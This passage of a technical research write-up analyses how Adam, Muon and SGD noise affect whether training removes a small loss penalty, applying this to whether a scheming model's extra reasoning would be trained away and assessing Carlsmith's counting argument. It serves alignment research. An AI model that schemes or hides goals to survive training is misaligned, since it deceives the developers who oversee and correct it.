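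Mixture-of-experts models are also trained with small added penalties. *Function Over Form* (2026) penalizes experts for behaving too much alike and finds the best results with a coefficient of about 10⁻⁵. Lower values fail to make the experts specialize, while higher ones overwhelm the main loss. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a penalty on using experts unevenly, with a good value near 10⁻³. Both papers found that a coefficient can be too small to be useful, but the two coefficients multiply different quantities, so they do not give a threshold in nats.

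A cleaner experiment would give a model a switch that has no effect on the task and add exactly δ·p nats to its loss, with a known amount of noise from token to token. The experimenter could vary δ, the starting probability p and the length of the run, and record the smallest δ at which training reliably turns the switch off. At a fixed batch size, that threshold should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens if the constraint is information about the loss difference, and to the number of updates if the constraint is how far the weights can move.

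## What Adam and similar optimizers do to small, consistent gradients

Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a very small gradient may barely move before training ends. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a related optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. A tiny gradient can then produce a full-sized step. How much this helps training respond to a small penalty depends on whether the gradient noise is also tiny.

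### Adam's two running averages

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. If g_t is the minibatch gradient at update t, then

m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η·m_t/(√v_t + ε)

The averages cover roughly the last 1/(1 − β₁) and 1/(1 − β₂) updates, which is 10 and 1,000 updates when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages at the start of training, when they contain few gradients. AdamW adds weight decay to the same update.

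Suppose a weight's gradient has a constant mean g and varies between minibatches with standard deviation σ (here the noise of a whole minibatch, not of a single token). On average m is g and v is g² + σ². If v is steady and ε is negligible, the average step has size

η·g/√(g² + σ²)

When a weight's average gradient g is much larger than the standard deviation σ of its noise, Adam's average step is about the learning rate η, however small g is. When noise dominates, the average step is about η·g/σ. A weight with g/σ = 0.01 therefore drifts in the right direction by about 1% of the learning rate per step, while its individual steps are much larger and mostly random.

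The original paper, *Adam* (2014), calls m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio and notes that η roughly bounds the step. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a strict bound of η√C, where C = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂). At the settings above, this bound is 10η. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) interprets Adam as a softened form of sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. The softening shrinks the step when noise dominates.

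### A gradient a thousand times smaller

The table compares the weight in the toy model with two weights whose slopes are a thousand times smaller. We calculated the drift over 350,000 updates, with learning rates of 0.2 for SGD and 2×10⁻⁴ for Adam.

| Weight | Slope | Noise per update | Drift under SGD | Drift under Adam | Drift/diffusion, both optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy weight | 3×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻³ | 2.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
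| Slope and noise 1,000 times smaller | 3×10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.0021 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Only the slope 1,000 times smaller | 3×10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁻³ | 0.0021 | 0.0007 | 0.0059 |

Learning rates for SGD and Adam are not comparable, so it is more useful to compare two weights trained with the same optimizer. If one weight's slope is a thousand times smaller than the other's, SGD moves it a thousand times less far, regardless of the noise. Adam moves it as far as the other weight if its noise is also a thousand times smaller, but a thousand times less far if both weights have the same noise.

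The ratio of drift to diffusion is the same for both optimizers because Adam divides the signal and the noise by the same number. Over T updates, its drift is ηTg/σ and its diffusion is η√T, so

drift/diffusion = (g/σ)·√T

which is also the ratio for plain SGD. Adam therefore leaves the information limit where it was.

Adam does change the movement limit. When noise dominates, it behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η/σ, so the limit for moving one weight a distance d becomes σd²/(ηT). For the toy weight, this limit is 4.3×10⁻⁵ nats, slightly above the reference penalty, so training would end with the computation only partly removed.

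Larger batches also raise the movement limit less under Adam than under SGD. With batches ten times larger and the same number of tokens, σ falls by a factor of √10, so the limit rises by a factor of 3.2 instead of ten. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Merrill and colleagues did in their branched runs, cancels the remaining increase.

### When rescaling changes the ratio

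Adam leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged only if the noise level is constant. Suppose the slope is steady, but quiet periods alternate with equally long periods that have ten times as much noise. SGD weights all gradients equally, so most of the noise in its accumulated sum comes from the noisy periods. Adam gives gradients from the quiet periods ten times as much weight as those from the noisy periods, and by our calculation its accumulated ratio is 3.9 times SGD's. But if the slope is present only in the noisy periods, Adam's ratio is about 30% lower than SGD's. Both effects require periods longer than the averaging time of v.

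A direction that involves several weights can show the same gain. For example, Adam improves the ratio by a factor of 3.9 when two weights have equal slopes and independent noise, but one is ten times noisier.

Correlated noise can reverse the advantage. For example, one weight might have a slope of 10 and noise n, and another a slope of 1 and noise −10n, where n is the same random number. Under SGD, the two noises' effects on the penalty cancel, but Adam scales the noises to equal size, so their effects no longer cancel.

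Noise can also be correlated from one update to the next, for example if the training text arrives grouped by topic. This noise accumulates faster than √T under both optimizers, and v can't correct for it because v measures only how large the gradients are. If the correlation between neighbouring updates is 0.5 and fades geometrically, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 1.7.

An optimizer that normalizes each minibatch's gradient separately can move a weight the wrong way when rare gradients are much larger than the rest. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.01 in 99% of minibatches and −2 in the others. The mean gradient is about −0.01, so the weight should rise, but sign descent lowers it in 99% of updates. Adam mostly avoids this when v averages over many minibatches, because it then divides the large and small gradients by nearly the same number.

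Momentum, the averaging in m, makes individual steps less noisy. But each minibatch's gradient, including its noise, still adds its full amount to the weight over several updates. For a steady slope, momentum therefore hardly changes the ratio of accumulated signal to accumulated noise.

When √v is well below ε, Adam effectively divides by ε and behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η/ε, so smaller gradients again produce smaller steps. In a model with a trillion weights and a total gradient of length 0.1, a typical gradient entry is 10⁻⁷. If ε is 10⁻⁸, a weight whose gradients are a thousand times smaller than that takes steps about a hundredth as large as it would without ε. These settings are illustrative, but they show that ε can matter in a large model. It scales down the signal and the noise equally, so the weight moves more slowly but its signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

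### Rare tokens

Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on language, and much of the evidence for why concerns rare tokens. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to these tokens. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. Rare words together make up a large part of the text, although each one matters little on its own.

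They then reproduced the problem with images, where SGD normally does well. They took a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on copies of the digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the added half of the data, while Adam learned both halves.

A simplified example from the same paper shows the mechanism. Give each class k its own weight and multiply its loss by the class's frequency π_k. After t updates of gradient descent, the remaining error is

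w_k(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)^t · w_k(0)

The most frequent class sets the largest η at which training stays stable. With η = 1/π₁, that class converges in one update, while a class a thousand times rarer needs about 690 updates to halve its error. Sign descent moves both classes at the same speed.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same gap when they used all the data at every update, so minibatch noise cannot be its main cause. Sign descent did about as well as Adam, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD. These results fit the calculation above, in which Adam relaxes the movement limit but not the information limit. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that class imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage. By making the examples nearly orthogonal, they also constructed imbalanced data that gradient descent learned quickly.

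In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how the gap grows with vocabulary size for models that predict each token from the one before it. They assumed that the kth most frequent token appears with frequency proportional to 1/k, which is roughly true of text. With d tokens in the vocabulary, gradient descent needs on the order of d^(1−r) updates to cut the excess loss to a fraction r of its starting value, so the number of updates grows almost in proportion to d when r is small. Sign descent needs on the order of √d updates. For 32,000 tokens and r = 0.1, their formulas give roughly 5,700 updates for gradient descent and 210 for sign descent (our calculation).

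The result depends on how fast the frequencies fall. If they fall much faster than 1/k, the number of updates gradient descent needs stops growing with vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs about √d updates. Sign descent also needs a learning rate chosen for the length of the run, because its weights eventually oscillate around the optimum. The theory uses squared error and omits momentum and minibatch noise, but its predictions were close to the behaviour of a bigram model on real web text.

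Minibatch noise would reduce Adam's benefit. If a weight matters only for a token of frequency p, its mean gradient is proportional to p and its gradient noise is proportional to √p. When noise dominates, the weight's drift is therefore proportional to √p under Adam and to p under SGD. If one token is a thousand times rarer than another, its weight drifts about 32 times more slowly under Adam and 1,000 times more slowly under SGD.

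A schemer's extra reasoning probably runs through weights that nearly every token uses. Training on other text keeps the gradients for those weights noisy, however small the penalty is, so the rare-token results are only weak evidence that Adam would remove that reasoning faster.

### Muon

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon treats it as a whole. A gradient matrix is a sum of components, each of which pairs a pattern in a layer's input with a pattern in its output. The strength of each component is a singular value. If M is the running average of the gradient and M = USVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S, Muon's update is

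W_new = W − η·UVᵀ

Muon sets the strength of every non-zero component to one. If one component is a thousand times weaker than another, SGD moves the weights only a thousandth as far along it, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

Both *DeepSeek-V4* models use Muon for most of their weights and AdamW for the token embeddings, the prediction head and the normalization layers. DeepSeek rescales Muon's updates so that AdamW's settings still work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights, which control how tokens draw on one another, and reports better results than treating the heads together. But *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) found that in a small model (124.5 million parameters), separating the heads did worse than separating only the query, key and value matrices. Separating those three matrices lowered the loss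 by 0.025 nats compared with leaving them joined, which is over 800 times the reference penalty.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all learned the facts about the common people almost perfectly, but Muon learned those about the rare people faster and more evenly than Adam. In ordinary text training, Muon reached a loss of 3.57 nats and Adam 3.92, a surprisingly large gap that may partly reflect tuning. Using Muon on only the value, output and feed-forward weights, which are thought to store facts, gave a loss of 3.59.

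In theory, Muon can learn much faster than gradient descent. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single matrix that stores facts whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent b. After T steps, Muon's excess loss falls as about 1/T², while that of gradient descent falls no faster than about 1/T^(1−1/b), or 1/T^(1/3) for b = 1.5. Sign descent can match Muon if each fact has its own coordinates, but otherwise the signals from frequent facts obscure those from rare ones. The analysis uses exact gradients, so it leaves out gradient noise, the main obstacle when a penalty is faint.

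*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) proves that when every entry of the gradient has equal, independent Gaussian noise much larger than the true gradient, Muon's average update is approximately the true gradient multiplied by a constant. SGD with a suitable learning rate has the same average update, so under Muon, as under SGD, a gradient component a thousand times weaker produces movement a thousand times slower. For large square matrices, we calculate from the paper's formula that Muon without momentum drifts at about 85% of Adam's speed if both optimizers take steps of the same typical size. Its accumulated signal-to-noise ratio is also about 15% lower than Adam's.

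Real gradient noise has more structure, and Muon can keep some of its advantage under it. Chen and colleagues show that for two facts, Muon without momentum learns both at the same long-run rate only if the batch contains more than about 0.69/p examples, where p is the frequency of the rarer fact. If that fact occurs once in a million examples, the batch must contain more than about 690,000. Momentum helps by averaging gradients over batches. With a coefficient of 0.95, it reduces noise as much as a batch 39 times larger would, provided the true gradient changes little over the batches being averaged.

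Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, similarly find that Muon's advantage over SGD depends on batch size. For a matrix of width 1,000, where the k-th most common fact has frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, their formulas give about 10,000 facts stored by one Muon update on a million examples and about 10 by one SGD update, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 30 examples, both store about 10. Muon gains its lead early in training, and later the two optimizers improve at similar rates.

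Text is also unpredictable, because the same context can have many continuations. This leaves noise in a fact's gradient even as the average gradient vanishes near the optimum, so even a frequent fact can have a very noisy gradient, as Chen and colleagues find. Under simplifying assumptions, they predict that Muon then approaches the optimum at a rate proportional to √(Bp), compared with p for SGD. A penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ nats late in training is probably in this noisy regime, where Muon equalizes components much less than its update rule suggests.

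### Estimating the available movement

To judge whether a weak gradient can move the weights far enough, first find out which optimizer updates the weights in question, since one model may use several. Then look up the learning rate at every stage, the batch size, β₁, β₂, ε and the weight decay λ. For Adam, the movement can be estimated in three steps:

1. Find the change Δ_i that each weight needs. The planted side task described earlier would give a rough direction and distance.
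2. Read v_i from the optimizer's saved state and compute q_i = Δ_i/(√v_i + ε). Shift the model slightly along q and measure how fast the average loss falls, using enough batches to separate the slope from the noise.
3. Divide that slope by the sum of the Δ_i². The result is the fraction of the change that Adam completes per unit of learning rate. Multiply it by the sum of the learning rates over the remaining updates.

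For the toy weight, the fraction is 0.01 and the learning rates sum to 70, so the weight covers 70% of the distance. This assumes v and the slope stay the same, so the measurement is worth repeating at several checkpoints.

Weight decay can sharply reduce the estimate. If the change requires a weight to move away from zero, decay eventually balances the drift, and 1/λ replaces the sum of the learning rates when 1/λ is much smaller than that sum. With λ = 0.1, the slope in the toy example could then hold a weight at only 10% of the required distance from zero. If the change requires the weight to shrink, decay helps and may remove the computation even when δ is zero.

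Muon has no v for each weight, so this shortcut doesn't work. An experimenter who has added a known penalty can instead compute every update twice from the same minibatches, with and without the penalty's gradient, and average the difference along Δ. Both versions contain the same text noise, so much of it cancels. Each version also needs its own momentum average, or the comparison will miss most of the penalty's effect.

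## The effective temperature of SGD and its choice between nearly equal solutions

At a fixed learning rate, gradient noise keeps moving the weights even after the loss has levelled off, much as heat keeps the particles of a warm object moving. If the comparison holds, the chance of finding the weights near one solution rather than another depends on the loss difference δ divided by an effective temperature, and on the volume of weight space around each solution. A schemer with a slightly higher loss could then be the more likely outcome if its solutions took up more volume.

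### From noisy updates to a probability distribution

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation, which replaces separate updates with continuous motion:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B)·R(θ) dW

Time t advances by η at each update, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = Σ, the covariance of single-example gradients, so that the random term matches the gradient noise. The learning rate and batch size appear only in the ratio η/B, so two runs with the same ratio should behave alike after training on the same amount of data. In one of the paper's tests, an image classifier trained with η = 0.001 and batches of 128 had almost the same loss curve as one trained with η = 0.005 and batches of 640.

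Now assume that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, is independent between directions and does not depend on the weights. For a single weight w with probability density ρ(w), the slope carries probability downhill at a rate L′ρ. The noise spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones at a rate Tρ′, where

T = ησ²/(2B)

In equilibrium the two flows cancel, so L′ρ + Tρ′ = 0, and the solution is

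ρ(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T)

This is the Gibbs distribution, and it has the same form for any number of weights. T is the effective temperature, measured in nats like the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues give a formula with a temperature four times as high, but the value here follows from their own differential equation.

The one-weight toy model shows when the Gibbs distribution applies. In its top row, the learning rate is 0.2 and the noise per update is 0.003, so T = 0.2 × 0.003²/2 = 9×10⁻⁷ nats. The distribution puts the weight about 0.03 from the lean end on average. With ten times as much noise, T is 9×10⁻⁵, and the distribution puts the weight in the lean half 54% of the time. Both predictions match the toy's table. The other two runs end before they reach equilibrium. With the smaller learning rate, the distribution would put the weight about 0.003 from the lean end, but the weight gets only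 a fifth of the way there. With the hump, the weight stays at the higher-loss end, even though the equilibrium odds favour the lean end by more than 10¹⁴ to one.

### The odds between two minima

Near the bottom of a basin, the loss is roughly quadratic, and its curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Integrating the Gibbs distribution around two minima, A and B, gives the odds between them:

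p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/T)

The exponential makes the minimum with the lower loss more likely. The determinant is the product of the curvatures, so the square root is the ratio of the two minima's volumes and makes the wider one more likely. The table gives the odds for the reference penalty when the minima have equal widths, and when the higher-loss minimum is ten times as wide in one direction, where its curvature is therefore a hundred times smaller.

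| Temperature (nats) | δ/T | Odds, equal widths | Odds, costly minimum ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 10¹³ to 1 for the lean one | 10¹² to 1 for the lean one |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 20 to 1 for the lean one | 2 to 1 for the lean one |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 | 1.3 to 1 for the lean one | 7 to 1 for the costly one |

The two factors cancel at a temperature of about 1.3×10⁻⁵. In other words, SGD at equilibrium favours the solution with the lowest free energy, L − T·ln V, where V is the solution's volume. Population genetics has a similar balance, with population size in place of 1/T.

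Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, looked for this trade-off in image classifiers. They trained networks at different ratios of learning rate to batch size and located a minimum of the training loss near the end of each run. For one network, VGG16, noisier training led to minima with higher loss and lower curvature, as the formula predicts. But the same pattern could arise without equilibrium if noisy runs avoided sharply curved regions early on and never returned to them.

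### Total noise and temperature

A run can lose a lot to noise and still have a very low temperature. In a direction with curvature h, the Gibbs distribution gives the weight a variance of T/h around the minimum. The average loss from this movement is ½h × T/h = T/2, whatever the curvature. With D active directions, the excess loss is

excess = D·T/2 = η·tr(Σ)/(4B)

The excess therefore depends on the total noise across all directions, while the temperature depends on the noise in each one. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, give nearly the same formula, (d − 1)T/2, for a model with d weights and equal noise in every direction. The formula has d − 1 instead of d because changing the length of the weight vector does not affect their model's loss.

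Suppose that noise raises a large model's loss by 0.05 nats and acts on a billion directions. (Both numbers are illustrative.) Then

T = 2 × 0.05/10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰ nats

The reference penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ is 1,700 times smaller than the excess loss but 300,000 times larger than the temperature. If two solutions had equal volumes and differed in loss by this penalty, the equilibrium odds would favour the lower-loss solution by e^300,000 to one. So a penalty that is tiny compared with the total effect of noise on the loss may still determine which solution SGD favours at equilibrium.

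### What counting schemers would have to show

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses the argument that training might be more likely to find a schemer because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to do what its developers intended. At equilibrium, the odds depend on how much volume schemers occupy in weight space rather than on how many goals lead to scheming. If schemers have a loss higher by δ, they must occupy e^(δ/T) times as much volume as non-schemers to be equally likely. At T = 10⁻¹⁰, that ratio has about 130,000 digits.

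The ratio can be this large because a solution's volume scales with the product of its widths in all directions. A solution that is 0.03% wider in each of a billion directions has about e^300,000 times the volume. The number of directions cancels out of the break-even width advantage, which is δ divided by twice the excess loss. With an excess loss of 0.05 nats, a width advantage of 0.03% per direction offsets the reference penalty in a model of any size.

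Counting goals gives a much weaker result. Carlsmith's footnote supposes that a model has about 10¹⁵ concepts. If each concept, used as a goal, gave a separate schemer with as much volume as the only non-schemer, schemers would have 10¹⁵ (about e^35) times the non-schemer's volume. At T = 10⁻¹⁰, that advantage offsets a penalty of only 3.5×10⁻⁹ nats. At T = 10⁻⁶, it offsets 3.5×10⁻⁵ nats, slightly more than the reference penalty. A counting argument based on goals therefore needs a far higher temperature than the example's.

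Weights that a solution leaves unused matter more. Suppose the lean solution holds a weight in place with a curvature of 1, while the schemer's solution lets it vary freely over a distance of 1. At T = 10⁻¹⁰, this makes the schemer's volume about 40,000 times larger, which offsets a loss penalty of 1.1×10⁻⁹ nats. About 28,000 such weights would offset the reference penalty. Carlsmith's two estimates of how many parameters a simpler goal saves are on either side of this number. The lower estimate, 50 parameters, would offset 5×10⁻⁸ nats. The higher estimate, a millionth of a trillion parameters, would offset 0.001 nats, over 30 times the reference penalty.

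The extra reasoning probably constrains weights too, which reduces the schemer's volume at the same rate. Nobody has measured the volumes of the two kinds of solution, so we can't tell which has the advantage. These calculations also assume that noise is equal in every direction and that the training run has reached equilibrium.

### When the noise is unequal

Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured it in small networks that classify images of digits and objects. The rank of the noise covariance, which is the number of independent directions with detectable noise, was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. The size of the noise also varied greatly among those directions.

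If the excess of 0.05 nats came from 1% of a billion directions, the temperature would be 10⁻⁸ in those directions and zero in the others, where the weights would move downhill without noise. So the temperature that applies to a schemer's extra computation depends on which directions would remove that computation.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove that at equilibrium SGD minimizes a potential, balanced against entropy, and that this potential equals the loss only when the noise is equal in all directions. For example, suppose the loss is the sum of two terms, each depending on a different weight, and the temperatures of those weights are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. Solution A's loss is 4×10⁻⁵ lower than solution B's in the first term and 1×10⁻⁵ higher in the second, so its total loss is 3×10⁻⁵ lower. Dividing each difference by the temperature of its weight gives 0.4 in favour of A and 1 in favour of B. If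 the minima have equal widths, the odds are therefore about 1.8 to 1 in favour of B, even though its loss is higher.

Noise that varies from place to place also affects the result. For one weight, the equilibrium distribution becomes

ρ(w) ∝ (1/σ²(w)) · exp(−(2B/η)·∫ L′(w)/σ²(w) dw)

If the loss is flat but the noise variance is twice as high at one end, the weight spends half as much time there. Bradley and colleagues derive a version of this formula for many weights. The trade-off between depth and width remains, but in the new potential instead of the loss. Their derivation requires noise in every direction, so they have to modify SGD for networks with more weights than data. It also assumes that the noise does not make the weights circulate.

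Chaudhari and Soatto argue for a second departure, circulation, in which unequal noise makes the weights follow closed loops instead of jittering at random around a minimum. To test this, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes through shrunken images of digits. The weight changes contained slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals. However, slow settling in flat directions could also produce long correlations. Bradley and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that unequal noise always causes circulation.

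Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, isolated the effect of correlations in gradient noise. They trained a network with 1,320 weights to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, using either ordinary SGD or gradient descent with artificial noise. The artificial noise matched the variance of SGD's noise for each weight but was uncorrelated between weights. Over 50 runs of each, SGD found wider minima on average. About 10% of the curvatures were slightly negative, so some of these minima may have been saddle points, and the measured widths depend on how Zhang and colleagues filtered out small curvatures. Still, the result suggests that correlations in gradient noise can change which solution SGD finds, even if the variance of each weight's noise stays the same.

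### A model with an exact solution

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the exact equilibrium distribution for a family of simple networks. In the simplest deep case, the model has two weights, u and w, and predicts y from x as uwx, so its loss on an example is (uwx − y)². Doubling u and halving w leaves the loss unchanged, so many pairs of weights are equally good.

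SGD moves the weights along this curve of equally good pairs to a point where u and w have the same size, however small the noise is. This happens because the gradient for u is proportional to w and the gradient for w is proportional to u, so the larger weight gets the smaller random pushes. If the noise were equal in all directions, the weights would wander along the curve without limit.

The distribution of the product uw has a power-law tail and is not a Gibbs distribution. Above a critical value of η/B, all the probability collapses to u = w = 0. Near zero, the noise shrinks along with the weights, and once they reach zero nothing can move them. For data with y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, we calculate from the paper's formula that the critical value is 1/3. A computation built from two weights in series could therefore disappear even though it lowers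 the loss, if its benefit is small compared with its noise.

The result also depends on where training starts, since weights that begin at zero stay there. Networks contain many symmetries like the one between u and w, so Ziyin and colleagues consider the Gibbs picture a poor description of SGD in deep models. Their exact solutions cover only models whose output is proportional to the input, and they approximate SGD with the same kind of differential equation as Jastrzębski and colleagues. Their work shows that the odds of e^(δ/T) are wrong even in a very simple model, but we don't know the correct odds for a large one.

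### Measuring a temperature

A temperature may describe part of a network's behaviour even when ησ²/(2B) is the wrong formula for it. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a definition of temperature from physics that compares how far the weights move under a small steady push with how much they fluctuate on their own. In a one-layer classifier, the ratio of the two was constant as long as some training error remained, so the temperature was well defined. When the model could fit every example, the temperature approached zero.

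The temperature rose with the learning rate, as expected, but was highest at intermediate batch sizes. The update adds up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, so smaller batches also produce smaller steps, which probably explains much of this pattern.

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) define temperature as the change in average loss divided by the change in the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread. They trained small image classifiers for 1.6 million updates at a range of fixed learning rates. For a network too small to fit all its training images, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. For a larger network that could fit them all, the temperature behaved similarly at moderate learning rates but decayed toward zero at low ones, because the gradient noise disappears as a model that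 can fit every example approaches the optimum.

Language models trained on huge amounts of text are closer to the small network, because they can't predict every token with certainty. However, the experiment is a weak test of the theory. It defines the temperature as the one at which the observed loss and entropy give the lowest free energy, so it shows only that such a temperature exists and rises with the learning rate. The entropy estimates are also very uncertain, because they come from 1,000 snapshots of thousands of weights.

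The other 2025 study, on an analogy with an ideal gas, deals with scale-invariant networks, in which normalization layers cancel the overall size of the weights. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the output, so longer vectors make each update matter less. If r is the length, the effective learning rate is η/r², and the temperature on a sphere of radius one is

T = ησ²/(2r²)

Here σ² is the variance of a minibatch gradient at r = 1. With a fixed learning rate and weight decay λ, the length settles where the growth caused by noise balances the decay. The temperature is then

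T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1)))

Quadrupling the learning rate only doubles this temperature, because the weights also grow. Normalization layers are common in language models, so T may not be proportional to η there either.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 image classifier with 43,692 weights. The length of the weight vector followed the prediction except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. A predicted relation between entropy, learning rate and weight decay held to within about 3% after smoothing. The theory treats σ² as constant, but it changed with the settings, and at the strongest weight decay the temperature fell over part of the range as the learning rate rose. Because real noise is unequal, the true potential was unknown, so they could not check directly whether SGD minimized it.

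These definitions do not all have the same units, so their values are not interchangeable:

| Definition of temperature | Units of loss? | If the model fits every example |
|---|---|---|
| ησ²/(2B), or ησ²/(2r²) for scale-invariant networks | Yes | Falls as the noise σ² falls |
| Change in loss divided by change in entropy | Yes | Falls toward zero at low learning rates |
| Response to a push compared with fluctuations | Yes | Falls toward zero |
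| η/B or η/(2B) | No | Stays the same |
| Weights per training example | No | Stays the same |

Chaudhari and Soatto, Bradley and colleagues, and Ziyin and colleagues leave σ² out of the temperature, as in the fourth row, and describe the noise separately. The last definition, from Zhang and colleagues, does not involve gradient noise. The ratio δ/T is meaningful only if T is in units of loss.

None of these experiments measured how often SGD ended in each of two separate solutions with a known loss difference. They also used SGD without momentum, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained with Adam or Muon.

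### Large runs are probably far from equilibrium

Jastrzębski and colleagues warn that equilibrium can take exponentially long to reach and that the assumptions behind their odds are too restrictive for practical training. Equilibrium is slow mainly because of barriers between basins, but even flat ground takes a long time to explore. A random walk at temperature T needs about d²/(2ηT) updates to cover a distance d. With T = 10⁻¹⁰, η = 0.2 and d = 1, that is 25 billion updates. In 350,000 updates, the random walk moves a weight only about 0.004, whereas a constant slope of 3×10⁻⁵ could move it 2.1.

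This weakens the argument from unused weights. Their advantage in volume depends on each weight exploring its whole range, and at this temperature each would explore less than 1% of it. Random initialization spreads unused weights out from the start, so volume could still affect which basin a run begins in, but that effect doesn't depend on δ/T.

Differences between seeds also suggest that runs do not reach equilibrium. In a quadratic basin, the Gibbs distribution gives the loss a standard deviation of excess loss × √(2/D), where D is the number of active directions. With 50 million active directions and an excess of 0.05 nats, the standard deviation is 10⁻⁵ nats. The OpenEuroLLM runs, which used a model of that size, had an estimated spread between seeds of 2.67×10⁻³ nats, about 270 times as much. Even if only 1% of the directions were active, the predicted spread would be 10⁻⁴ nats. Runs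 with different seeds apparently settle in different places and do not sample a common distribution.

Within a basin, the picture may still hold for sharply curved directions, because a direction with curvature h settles in about 1/(ηh) updates. At η = 0.2, any direction with a curvature well above 1.4×10⁻⁵ can settle within 350,000 updates. Suppose these directions become narrower along the path that removes a schemer's extra reasoning. The weights then respond to the slope of

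L + (T/2)·Σᵢ ln hᵢ

where the sum covers the settled directions. If a billion of them had curvatures 0.06% higher at the lean end, the second term would rise by 3×10⁻⁵ nats at T = 10⁻¹⁰ and cancel the reference penalty. Di Carlo and colleagues saw a similar effect in their image classifiers. An experimenter could look for it by starting two copies of a model partway along the path and training one with ordinary minibatches and the other with batches large enough to remove most of the noise. If only the second copy keeps moving toward the lean end, noise is what prevents training from acting on the penalty.

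## Crossing barriers between separate solutions

At equilibrium, a lower loss makes a basin more likely, but a run that starts in another basin has to get there first. If a barrier separates the two, the run stays in its starting basin until gradient noise pushes the weights over it. The time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the barrier and barely depends on the loss difference δ.

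### Kramers' escape rate

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle takes to leave a valley when heat keeps shaking it. For a single weight with uniform gradient noise, his formula gives an average wait of

updates ≈ 2π/(η·√(h_a·h_b)) · e^(b/T)

Here b is the height of the barrier above the bottom of the starting basin, T is the effective temperature (the strength of the noise in nats), and h_a and h_b are the magnitudes of the curvature at the bottom of the basin and the top of the barrier.

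The table gives our calculations for two barriers, with T = 10⁻⁵ nats, η = 0.2 and both curvatures equal to 0.01. Every run starts in the higher-loss basin and lasts 350,000 updates.

| Barrier b (nats) | Loss difference δ (nats) | Average wait to leave the higher-loss basin | Average wait to return | Runs that end in the lower-loss basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ | 470,000 updates | 9.4 million updates | 52% |
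| 5×10⁻⁵ | 6×10⁻⁵ | 470,000 updates | 190 million updates | 53% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁵ | 69 million updates | 1.4 billion updates | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6×10⁻⁵ | 69 million updates | 28 billion updates | 0.5% |

Doubling the barrier makes the wait about 150 times longer. Doubling δ makes a return less likely, because the barrier is b + δ high from the other side, but it does not speed up the first crossing.

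The formula is exact only when the temperature is far below the barrier. In the simulations in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026), it was still a reasonable approximation when the temperature was about a fifth of the barrier, as in the first two rows.

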